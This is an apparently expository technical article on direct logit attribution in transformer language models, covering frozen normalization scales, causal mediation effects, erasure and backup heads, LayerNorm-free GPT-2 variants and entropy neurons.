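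The cancellation isn't exact, because the frozen scale differs between prompts. Suppose a head's output has a dot product of 6 with the "Mary" minus "John" direction on both prompts. If the scale is 3 on the prompt where "Mary" is correct and 4 on the prompt where "John" is correct, the contributions are 2 and −1.5, which average to 0.25. After finding a head whose attribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, Janiak and colleagues recommended testing prompts with different correct answers.

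### The second baseline

The choice of w settles which tokens we compare. There is a separate comparison in the component's output, because projecting the whole vector cᵢ implicitly compares it with a vector of zeros. A component that writes the same vector on every prompt therefore gets a contribution, although it says nothing about why this prompt has this answer. We can make the reference explicit:

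contribution relative to a reference = w · (cᵢ − rᵢ)/s

Here rᵢ can be zero, the component's average output over a set of prompts, or its output on a matched prompt. Suppose that w is "Mary" minus "John", and that a head's output has a dot product with w of 4.5 when "Mary" is right and 3.3 on the matched prompt where "John" is right. With s = 3, its contribution on the first prompt is

- 1.5 relative to zero
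- 0.2 relative to its average over the two prompts
- 0.4 relative to the matched prompt

Most of the 1.5 is a bias toward "Mary" that appears with both prompts. This bias counts toward the model's actual logit difference, but it doesn't help explain how the model tells the two prompts apart.

With a nonzero reference, the contributions no longer add up to the logit difference. The gap is w · r/s plus the folded bias, where r is the sum of the references, and it should appear as a separate baseline term. If the references come from a matched prompt, this baseline is not quite that prompt's own logit difference, because the formula divides by the clean run's scale rather than the matched prompt's.

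As in mean ablation, the average also depends on which prompts are included. To compare an attribution with an ablation, the reference should be the same vector that the ablation puts in, or the two numbers will differ merely because their references do.

In some experiments the reference makes little difference. McGrath and colleagues measured the centred logit of the most likely token on factual prompts, with zero as the reference. In their resample ablations, an attention layer's outputs on other prompts contributed about zero to that token's logit on average. This is expected when the other prompts have unrelated answers. A large constant contribution is more likely when every prompt uses the same two names or has a yes/no answer.

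### Splitting the contrast into features

A logit difference can still combine several distinctions. "Verify" and "assume" differ in meaning, spelling and frequency, and a component might write along any of these. Sparse Readout Prism, He and colleagues' autoencoder for the unembedding directions, separates them. It rewrites each token's direction as

u_t = μ + Σ_k z_{t,k} g_k + e_t

where μ is the average direction, g_k is the direction of feature k, z_{t,k} is how much of that feature token t uses, and e_t is the error. For a Qwen model with two billion parameters, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which each token uses at most 256. Subtracting one token from another gives

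u_A − u_B = Σ_k (z_{A,k} − z_{B,k}) g_k + (e_A − e_B)

The average cancels, and so does any feature that both tokens use equally. If hᵢ = (γ ⊙ cᵢ)/s is a component's output after the frozen normalization, its contribution through feature k is

(z_{A,k} − z_{B,k}) × (g_k · hᵢ)

and the error contributes (e_A − e_B) · hᵢ.

He and colleagues used this method to find the large opposing contributions behind the final layer's modest net contribution in favor of "verify" over "assume". In that example, the error accounted for 0.09 of the 4.35 logits that the attribution assigned across the whole model.

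The features reconstruct that example unusually well. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the features alone gave the right sign and came within 50 percent of the true value in 72 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model. The success rate fell to 23 percent for the smallest margins, where the two tokens were nearly tied. In a separate test, the features always got the sign right when the top token was compared with the vocabulary average, but only 82 percent of the time when it was compared with the runner-up.

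He and colleagues also removed individual feature directions from the final vector and measured the change in the logit difference. The contributions tracked these changes closely, but in the three Qwen models the changes were typically 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as predicted. They looked for the cause in the two smaller models and found that the feature directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of others. The test altered only the vector that enters the unembedding, so it checks how the score divides among features, not what would happen if an earlier layer stopped writing them. The division isn't unique, since two dictionaries can rebuild the same score and assign different amounts to their features.

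## Direct, indirect and total effects

An attribution comes from a clean run, so it doesn't by itself tell us what would happen if we changed the model. To connect the two, we need exact definitions of a component's effect. These come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill may raise a woman's risk by one route and lower it by another. Pearl's definitions separate three quantities:

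- The total effect is the change in her risk if she takes the pill.
- The natural direct effect is the change if she takes the pill but becomes pregnant, or not, exactly as she would have without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change if she does not take the pill but becomes pregnant, or not, as she would have with it.

Pregnancy is the mediator, the variable that carries the indirect effect. Doctors can't observe the same woman both with and without the pill, so they estimate these effects by comparing groups of women. With a neural network, we can run the same prompt as often as we like and change one thing each time.

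### The definitions for a transformer

Pearl's field writes interventions with a "do" operator. The expression

Y(u | do(Z = z′))

means the value of the outcome Y in situation u when we set Z to z′ ourselves, ignore the inputs that would normally determine Z, and recompute everything that depends on Z. For a language model, u is the prompt and Y might be the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". This is not the same as looking for prompts on which Z happens to equal z′, because such prompts would differ from ours in many other ways.

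In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used these ideas to study gender bias in language models. They changed a word in the prompt and treated a neuron or an attention head as the mediator. In one example, the prompt was "The nurse said that", and the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has with "man".

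McGrath and colleagues moved the intervention inside the model. They changed one component's output and treated the later components as the mediators, which is the version we need for comparison with direct logit attribution. Let C be the component, c its clean output and r the replacement. Let M stand for all later components, with outputs m(c) in the clean run and m(r) after we replace C and let them recompute. Then

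total effect = Y(u) − Y(u | do(C = r))

direct effect = Y(u) − Y(u | do(C = r, M = m(c)))

indirect effect = Y(u) − Y(u | do(C = c, M = m(r)))

Each effect is the clean value minus the intervened value, so a positive number means the component's clean output supported the answer more than the replacement did. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, as Rushing and Nanda do, so their signs are reversed. For the indirect effect, McGrath and colleagues also print a formula that takes the later components' outputs from a run on the other prompt. The formula above follows Pearl and takes those outputs from a run in which only C has changed, because the result would otherwise include differences between the prompts that are unrelated to C.

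The direct effect measures how much the component's own output moved the answer, given everything else the model did on that prompt. The total effect is how much the prediction would change without the component, which someone who wants to prune or edit the model needs to know. The indirect effect is useful for tracing where information came from. McGrath and colleagues expect components in the middle of a circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) to have large indirect effects and those at the end to have large direct effects.

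These names have another meaning in much of the literature. For Vig and colleagues, the "indirect effect" is everything that passes through a head, including what the head writes straight to the logits, and the "direct effect" is everything that bypasses it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) likewise uses "indirect effect" for the change in the output when we patch one component, which is the total effect in the definitions above. A head with a large direct logit attribution may therefore have a large "indirect effect" in a paper on activation patching, and the two measurements don't conflict.

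### Why only the final position has a direct effect

The attribution formula sums only what components write at the last position of the prompt. A vector written at an earlier position can affect the prediction only through a later attention head. When we measure a direct effect, we hold the outputs of those heads at their clean values, so the vector's direct effect is exactly zero.

In the sentence about Mary and John, for instance, some heads in GPT-2 Small detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. The model uses this information to choose "Mary", but the heads' output at that position has a direct logit attribution of zero.

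Position also matters when we compare an attribution with an ablation. Gupta and colleagues zeroed each head's output at every position in the prompt, but the direct contribution they compared this with comes only from the final position. Their ablation therefore also removed what the head had written at earlier positions, which acts only indirectly. To test the head's final write, we would have to ablate the head at the final position only.

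### Attribution as a direct effect

We can now prove that direct logit attribution with a frozen scale equals the direct effect of zero ablation. The logit difference is the sum of the components' attributions, (w · cᵢ)/s, plus the folded bias. To measure the direct effect of component i, we replace cᵢ with r and hold the later components at their clean outputs. The earlier components can't change, because they don't read anything that component i writes. If we also freeze s, every term except one cancels when we subtract the intervened output from the clean one:

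direct effect = (w · cᵢ)/s − (w · r)/s

For zero ablation, r = 0, so the second term is zero and the direct effect equals the component's attribution. For any other replacement, the second term is the attribution that r would get, so the direct effect is the component's contribution relative to r.

McGrath and colleagues give essentially this proof, but they write the direct effect of zero ablation as equal to the attribution. With their order of subtraction, the direct effect is the negative of the attribution. They also say that attribution only approximates the direct effect, because holding every later component fixed does not hold s fixed.

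### From the direct effect to the total effect

For the total effect, we replace cᵢ and let the later components recompute. Let aⱼ be the attribution of component j in the clean run and aⱼ′ its attribution after the replacement, with both divided by the clean scale. Subtracting one sum from the other gives

total effect = direct effect + Σⱼ (aⱼ − aⱼ′)

where j runs over the later components at the final position. The sum on the right is the indirect effect. If we leave cᵢ alone and give the later components the outputs they would have had after the replacement, these terms are exactly what changes.

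The total effect is not always the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. Giving the drug without aspirin, which the patient wouldn't take if untreated, does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treatment cures the patient. Pearl derives the additive relation for linear models, in which one variable's effect can't depend on the level of another.

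With the scale frozen, the relation holds even though later components may respond to cᵢ in complicated, nonlinear ways, because the last step only adds up their outputs. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for patching, that the interaction between a component and the routes around it is zero whenever their effects on the output add. Unfreezing the scale adds a term for the change in s, which Rushing and Nanda include, as do Gupta and colleagues.

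Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the direct effect minus the total effect (in the signs used here), so it is the indirect effect with its sign reversed. It can be negative. When the direct effect is positive and the later components do worse after the ablation, they call this downstream breakage.

### Four small cases

Suppose each component writes a single number, its contribution to the logit difference, and that we freeze the scale and ablate with zero.

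**A component in the last layer.** Suppose the final MLP layer contributes 1.5 to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes 2.0. No later component reads the MLP's output, so removing it lowers the logit difference by exactly 1.5. In GPT-2, only the final MLP layer has this property, because that layer reads the output of the last attention heads. In the Pythia models, whose attention and MLP parts run in parallel within each layer, the attention heads in the last layer have it too.

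**Erasure.** A writer contributes 1.0, and a later component reads this and contributes −0.7, which leaves 0.3. If we remove the writer, the later component has nothing to cancel and also contributes zero. Rushing and Nanda use the same proportions to explain erasure.

**Backup.** A primary component contributes 1.0. A second component contributes nothing while the primary is present, but 0.7 when it is missing.

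An early component writes nothing along w, but a later head needs its signal to find the right name. The head contributes 2.0 with the signal and nothing without it.

| Case | Clean output | Output after removal | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Erasure | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
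| Early component | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

McGrath and colleagues give toy models of erasure and backup in which the later component compensates completely, so the total effect is zero. Mueller retells a philosophers' example that works like complete erasure. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. For the same reason, we can't infer that a component affects the output just because it affects another component that does.

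### Telling erasure from backup

Erasure and backup have the same direct, indirect and total effects in the table, but their clean runs differ. With erasure, 0.7 of the writer's contribution is canceled in the clean run, so its attribution of 1.0 overstates how much of it reached the output. With backup, all of the primary's 1.0 reached the output, and the backup supplies its 0.7 only because we removed the primary. If the aim is to explain the clean run, the gap between attribution and ablation is therefore a reason to distrust the attribution under erasure and the ablation under backup.

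The clean output also differs between the cases, but in a real model it includes hundreds of other contributions. The later component's own attribution in the clean run separates the cases, since it is −0.7 for the eraser and 0 for the backup. Gupta and colleagues use this attribution to distinguish heads that were already suppressing the answer from other components that change after an ablation. A component can also do both. If its contribution goes from −0.3 to 0.4, 0.3 of the change is erasure that no longer happens and 0.4 is new support.

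Wendler's (2024) short note on the method, *Direct logit attribution*, blurs this distinction. It splits the logits into what a head writes and what all later computation writes, and calls the second part the indirect effect. But an indirect effect is a change in what later components write, so we can't obtain it from the clean run alone. In the example, the second part is −0.7 for erasure and 0 for backup, while the indirect effect is −0.7 for both.

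A negative contribution in the clean run also does not establish erasure. Rushing and Nanda note that some earlier component might cause both the positive write and the negative one, without either affecting the other. Removing the component responsible for the positive write would then leave the negative contribution unchanged, so we need to measure that contribution before and after the removal.

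The result can also depend on how finely we divide the model. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small Pythia model. On the tokens they studied, the last MLP layer nearly always had a positive contribution in the clean run. But the neuron in that layer that compensated most for the ablation typically had a negative contribution in the clean run, which became less negative after the ablation. If we had looked only at the layer's total, we might have mistaken this change for backup.

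Even finding a backup requires an intervention. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation and gradient, and ablating either one changes nothing. Their method first removes the known primary heads, then measures how much the effect of ablating each remaining head grows. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked a known backup head above another head chosen at random about 94 percent of the time, while the best attribution score from the intact model did so about 67 percent of the time.

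### Why joint ablations do not add up

Direct effects are additive when the scale is frozen, so the direct effect of zeroing ten heads is the sum of their ten attributions. Total effects are not, even in the small cases above:

| Case | Remove the first component | Remove the second | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Early component and its reader | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

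In each case, removing the first component changes the second, unless we have removed the second as well. When we remove both, the backup can't supply its 0.7, and the model loses the reader's 2.0 only once, although the sum counts it twice. This would happen even in a linear network. In a real transformer, the remaining components also respond nonlinearly. For instance, a head might shift its attention to another name only after two separate signals are gone, so its response to losing both is not the sum of its responses to losing each one.

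The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is called an interaction. It is 0.7 for both erasure and backup, so we can't use it to tell them apart either, but we can do so by removing the second component alone. For a larger set, Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets.

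The choice of output measure can itself create interactions. In GPT-2 Small, Vig and colleagues found that the effects of intervening on each neuron separately summed to 4.0, while intervening on all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. They interpreted the gap as synergy between neurons, but much of it probably comes from the measure. They divided the new ratio of probabilities by the old one and subtracted one, and ratios multiply. An increase by a factor of 113 is only 4.7 on a logarithmic scale. Logit differences avoid this problem because they are already logarithms of ratios.

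Large interactions remain when researchers measure effects as logit differences. Gong and colleagues found that removing GPT-2 Small's three main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the task with their outputs on prompts containing three unrelated names, and the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in the same way, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been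 ablated.

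## Testing the frozen normalization scale against exact removal

Direct logit attribution equals the direct effect of zero ablation only if the scale s stays at its clean value. When we remove a component, the model computes a new scale s′ from the vectors that remain. The exact direct effect includes this change, even though every later component keeps its clean output.

### The error from freezing

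Write x₋ᵢ for everything in the final residual stream except component i. The folded bias is the same before and after the removal, so it cancels, and the exact direct effect is

(w · x)/s − (w · x₋ᵢ)/s′

Since x = cᵢ + x₋ᵢ, we can rearrange this as

exact direct effect = (w · cᵢ)/s + (1/s − 1/s′) × (w · x₋ᵢ)

The first term is the attribution, and the second is what freezing the scale leaves out. The second term depends on how much the removal changes the scale and how strongly the rest of the model favors the answer, not on what the component writes along w. If the scale falls and the rest of the model favors the answer, the remaining contributions grow and make up for part of the loss, so the exact effect is smaller than the attribution.

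In the four-dimensional example, removing head A leaves (0, −1, 1, 2), whose root mean square is 1.22. The dot product with w is 1, so the logit difference falls from 2.00 to 1/1.22 = 0.82. Head A's exact effect is therefore 1.18, compared with an attribution of 1.67. Removing head B leaves (6, −2, 1, 3) and raises the scale to 3.54. The logit difference becomes 8/3.54 = 2.26, so head B's exact effect is −0.26, compared with an attribution of −0.67.

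| Component removed | Scale afterward | Attribution | Exact direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.74 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Head A | 1.22 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Head B | 3.54 | −0.67 | −0.26 |
| MLP | 2.35 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Sum | | 2.00 | 1.45 |

The embedding has zero attribution, but removing it raises the logit difference to 2.19 because its vector was making the divisor larger. The exact effects add up to only 1.45, so we need the frozen scale to divide the logit difference among the components.

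Head B raises the scale when we remove it because its vector points against the rest of the stream. For RMSNorm with d dimensions,

s′² = s² − (2 x₋ᵢ · cᵢ + |cᵢ|²)/d

so the scale falls unless the dot product of the component with everything else is negative enough to outweigh the component's own squared length. A component at right angles to the rest of the stream always lowers the scale when we remove it. If it supplies 4 percent of the stream's squared length, the scale falls by about 2 percent.

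The exact direct effect takes little compute to calculate. Once we have stored x and cᵢ from the clean run, we can subtract cᵢ from x and recompute the scale without running the model again. We can therefore measure the freezing error on any prompt for which we have the attributions.

### Why raw logits suffer more

Suppose removing a head lowers the scale by 2 percent, so every other contribution grows by about 2 percent. If the head's attribution is 0.3 out of a raw logit of 12.3, the other 12.0 grows by 0.24. The head's exact effect is then only about 0.06, and the attribution is five times the exact effect. If the head's attribution is 0.3 out of a logit difference of 2.0, the other 1.7 grows by about 0.03. The exact effect is then about 0.27, and the attribution is only about a tenth too large.

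The frozen-scale estimate can also have the wrong sign. Removing a component raises a positive logit if the component's share of that logit is smaller than the fraction by which the scale falls. If the scale falls by 2 percent, removing a head lowers the 12.3 logit only if the head contributes more than 0.25 to it. For the 2.0 logit difference, the threshold is 0.04.

Part of the error in a raw logit doesn't affect the model's predictions. The new scale multiplies every token's logit (apart from the bias) by the same factor, so any offset the logits share changes equally for all tokens and cancels in the softmax. A logit difference excludes this part of the error, but the rest can be large when the margin is large. Rushing and Nanda point out that two tokens' logits can differ by about 10, in which case a ratio s/s′ of 1.02 changes the difference by 0.2 logits. In many models, a head's direct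 effect counts as significant when it exceeds 1.

### Exact removal in GPT-2 Small

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues compared attribution with exact removal in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They took 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and computed both numbers for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. For the exact effect, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and applied the normalization again. The target was the logit of the correct next token, with no contrast token. They summarized the disagreement as

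average of |attribution − exact effect| / average of |exact effect|

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| After fine-tuning to work without LayerNorm | 0% | 0–0% |

The last row is zero because that model divides by a constant, so s and s′ are equal and the second term vanishes. This zero confirms that the code is correct, but the 49 percent is more informative because the algebra does not determine it in advance.

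Baroni and colleagues divided the average error by the average effect size because they saw no consistent proportional relationship between the two, so the ratio doesn't mean that a typical important head's attribution is wrong by half. The formula gives a reason to expect the lack of proportionality, since the error depends on the rest of the logit and not on what the head writes along w.

Suppose freezing overstates each of ten heads by 0.2 logits. One head has an attribution of 3.0 and an exact effect of 2.8, so its error is about 7 percent. The other nine have attributions of 0.1 and exact effects of −0.1, so each has an error of 200 percent and the wrong sign. Dividing the average error of 0.2 by the average effect size of 0.37 gives 54 percent. A figure near 50 percent can therefore occur when the most important head has a small relative error, but it could also come from large errors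 in a few important heads. We would need results for individual heads to distinguish these cases. I also expect a smaller error for logit differences, because the part of the error that all tokens share would cancel.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The method for removing LayerNorm comes from an earlier paper, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024), which replaced the standard deviation in each normalization of GPT-2 Small with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair. Its loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct token, normally about 3) stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Heimersheim therefore disabled the normalizations a few at a time and trained the model between removals to let it adjust. The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU. The resulting model's loss on web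 text was 3.00, compared with 2.97 for a model with the same amount of fine-tuning and its LayerNorm intact. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was 29.5 percent, compared with 30.0 percent.

Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They first removed the normalizations that feed the MLP layers, then those for the queries and keys, then those for the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. During training they added a penalty for differences in scale between token positions, because a fixed divisor works badly when some positions have much longer vectors than others. An early version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for larger models.

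On a filtered text collection, the models without LayerNorm had losses 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best version with it, and more training didn't close the gap. The filter excluded texts with tokens that were missing from the fine-tuning data, such as tabs and form feeds. When these texts were included, the largest model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, against 2.44 for the original. Three texts out of 10,000 caused this, with losses in the hundreds of thousands or more on many tokens. The median loss was close to the original's. LayerNorm probably prevents such failures because, unlike a constant divisor, it limits the length of the vector that the unembedding receives, and so limits the logits.

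Baroni and colleagues used the same models to test whether LayerNorm also causes the errors in attribution patching. That method estimates the result of patching an activation, without running the patch, by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a major source of error because its divisor makes the response depend on the size of the change. But on 480 prompts from the indirect object task, removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

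The two results are consistent because a direct effect passes through only one nonlinear step, the final normalization, so a constant divisor makes the attribution exact. The effect of a patch in an earlier layer also passes through the softmax in later attention heads and the nonlinear function in later MLP layers. Removing LayerNorm leaves those steps in place, and Baroni and colleagues think they probably cause the error. For the same reason, direct logit attribution in a model without LayerNorm still doesn't give the total effect of removing a head.

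Heimersheim left open whether findings in an altered model carry over to the original, and the two models clearly differ. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the first token's residual vector grows to nearly ten times the length of the others, but in the version without LayerNorm it stays about as long as the others. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 percent. The altered model is also more confident, as the average entropy of its predictions, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. A researcher who wants to understand GPT-2 Medium would therefore need to check that a mechanism found in the altered model also exists in the original.

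Heimersheim took the small loss penalty as evidence that treating the normalization as linear "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". I don't think this tells us much about attributions in the original model. The altered model's weights could adapt to a constant scale, whereas the original model stopped working when Heimersheim imposed one. But direct logit attribution freezes the scale less drastically, because it uses the true scale for each prompt and position. We can also measure the attribution's error in the original model, so we don't need the altered model as a substitute.

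### How much of the compensation comes from the scale

Researchers who first saw models recover from ablations looked for the cause in later heads and MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda also expected these to explain nearly all of the recovery, but found that part of it came from the final normalization. They derived a formula for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP parts run in parallel, where no later component can respond:

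change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × (change in the head's attribution)

Here the logit excludes the folded bias, and the change is the new value minus the clean one. For zero ablation, the formula is the earlier one with its sign reversed. The first term comes from amplifying the existing logit, and it offsets the loss when the logit is positive and s′ is smaller than s.

They suggest that the scale usually falls because the outputs of different components are correlated. If a head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the total by more than its length alone would suggest. Output from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to point the same way, so substituting it doesn't restore the lost length. The fall should be largest where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are probably predicting the same token.

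To test this, Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a million tokens. They then looked at the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. The scale fell on

- 90.66 percent of these tokens with resample ablation
- 98.75 percent with mean ablation
- 100 percent with zero ablation

This order makes sense, because a resampled output adds some length of its own, an average output usually adds less, and zero adds none.

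For another head in the same layer, zero ablation shortened the residual stream by about 5 percent. Removing such a head lowers a logit only if the head supplies more than 5 percent of it. On some tokens, zero ablation raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. The change in scale must have caused this, because no later component could have. The size of the problem varies between heads. In GPT-2 Small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other methods for one head, but all three methods had similar effects for another.

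Rushing and Nanda then estimated how much of the compensation came from the normalization in several models. They ablated each head, added up the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the remaining compensation to the normalization. On the tokens where a head had its largest direct effects, the normalization compensated for around 30 percent of the head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

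This number is rough, as they acknowledge. On some tokens the normalization's compensation was many times the head's direct effect, which made averages that included these values meaningless. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, which removes negative values as well as extreme positive ones. With that cap, an average of 30 percent could also mean that the compensation exceeded the whole direct effect on 30 percent of tokens and was zero on the others. The paper's summary describes the figure as a share of the total compensation, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect. If total compensation offsets half of a direct effect, 30 percent of the direct effect is 60 percent of the total compensation.

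They also measured the correct token's logit relative to the vocabulary average, which is often much larger than the margin between two plausible answers. The normalization should matter less for a small margin. When Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, they found that the normalization changed the difference between the two names' logits by at most 0.21. Rescaling also doesn't seem to explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, because the signal that identifies them became sharper when Gong and colleagues froze the normalization.

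Rushing and Nanda regard this kind of compensation as a side effect of the intervention. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the normalization during the ablation. Freezing it brings the ablation's measured effect closer to the attribution, but that effect no longer shows how the model's actual output would change.

### Neurons that act through the scale

For most heads, the change in scale matters less than the direct contribution, but a few neurons work mainly by changing the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies these "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer. Their output vectors are unusually long but have nearly the same effect on every token's logit, so their attributions are almost no help in predicting which token the model will choose.

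When such a neuron fires more strongly, it lengthens the residual stream and raises s, so the model divides all its logits by a larger number. This makes the model less confident without favoring any other answer. Suppose a model has four tokens with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. Doubling s turns these into 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The tokens stay in the same order, but the first token's probability falls from 61 to 43 percent.

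This works because the unembedding matrix maps some directions to almost no change in any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in them. This is surprising because training penalizes large weights, so a long output vector that doesn't influence the prediction should shrink over time.

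One experiment measured the role of the scale by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens and recording the change in loss, once with the scale free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results didn't differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases freezing the scale removed most of the effect. These neurons are in the last layer, so no later component could have contributed to the difference.

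The normalization scale accounted for about 80 percent of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma models. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap. As evidence, they compared two versions of a small Pythia model and found that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, weakened the unembedding's response to its least influential directions.

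One of the GPT-2 Small neurons seems to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss. The neuron also responds to repetition. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a passage of 100 tokens twice, the model became very confident during the second copy. When they capped the neuron at its average activation, the model became even more confident, and the entropy of its predictions fell by up to 70 percent. Ranking neurons by attribution would miss this one, although it has a large effect on the probabilities.

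A low attribution can still help to find such neurons when combined with other evidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes a search for last-layer neurons that have long output vectors but affect all logits nearly equally. The search found mostly the same neurons before and after post-training, so these neurons don't explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. But length is not a reliable sign in every model. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so it searched for them by how much of each vector lies in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero.

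The models without LayerNorm provide a further test, because a constant divisor should disable these neurons if they act through the scale. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading neurons in GPT-2 Medium before and after removing LayerNorm. After the removal, the neurons' output vectors were still long and had little effect on the differences between logits. Replacing all three activations with their averages lowered the entropy by over 3 percent and changed the loss by only 0.1 percent in the original model, but changed neither in the model without LayerNorm.

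Losing these neurons may be one reason the altered models are overconfident, but it isn't the whole explanation. Ablating the top three neurons in the GPT-2 Small model with ordinary fine-tuning gave it the same entropy as the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons changed the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

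## Following a component's output through later layers

Freezing the scale causes an error in the last step of the calculation, but erasure by later components can make an attribution misleading even when the scale is right. We can look for erasure in a clean run by checking how much of a component's output remains in the residual stream at later layers.

### Measuring how much of a write remains

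Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio for this purpose:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

Here b is the output of the component we are following, and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the stream still has all of b, and a ratio of 0 means that it has nothing in b's direction. If a is instead the output of one later component, a ratio of −0.3 means that this output cancels 30 percent of b. Since dot products add, the ratio for the stream is the sum of the ratios for everything written to it so far.

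Other studies use cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a||b|), which runs from −1 to 1 and ignores the vectors' lengths. In the four-dimensional example, head A writes (5, 0, 0, 1) and head B writes (−1, 1, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is −0.69, but head B's projection ratio onto head A's output is only −0.19 because head B's vector is short. Along the "Mary" minus "John" direction, head B's −2 cancels 40 percent of head A's 5, and this is the only one of the three measurements that concerns the logits.

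The two heads are also in the same layer, so neither can read the other's output, and their opposition isn't erasure.

### A head whose output later heads remove

GELU-4L is a four-layer transformer, similar in design to GPT-2, that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Janiak and colleagues ran it on 300 samples of its training data and followed each component's output through the later layers. The clearest case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero). The projection ratio of the residual stream onto this head's output was about 1 after the head wrote to the stream, stayed there through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2.

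Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently counteracted L0H2's output. The median projection ratio of their summed output was −0.907, so in the median case they together removed about 91 percent of what L0H2 had written. In a quarter of cases the ratio was below −1.128, meaning they more than cancelled L0H2's output.

To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input to the heads' value vectors, leaving their attention patterns unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the individual heads' ratios went from clearly negative to nearly zero. This is erasure in the strict sense, because the heads cancel L0H2's output only when it is present in their value input. The ratio fell again after layer 2 in the modified run, so later components probably contribute to the erasure too.

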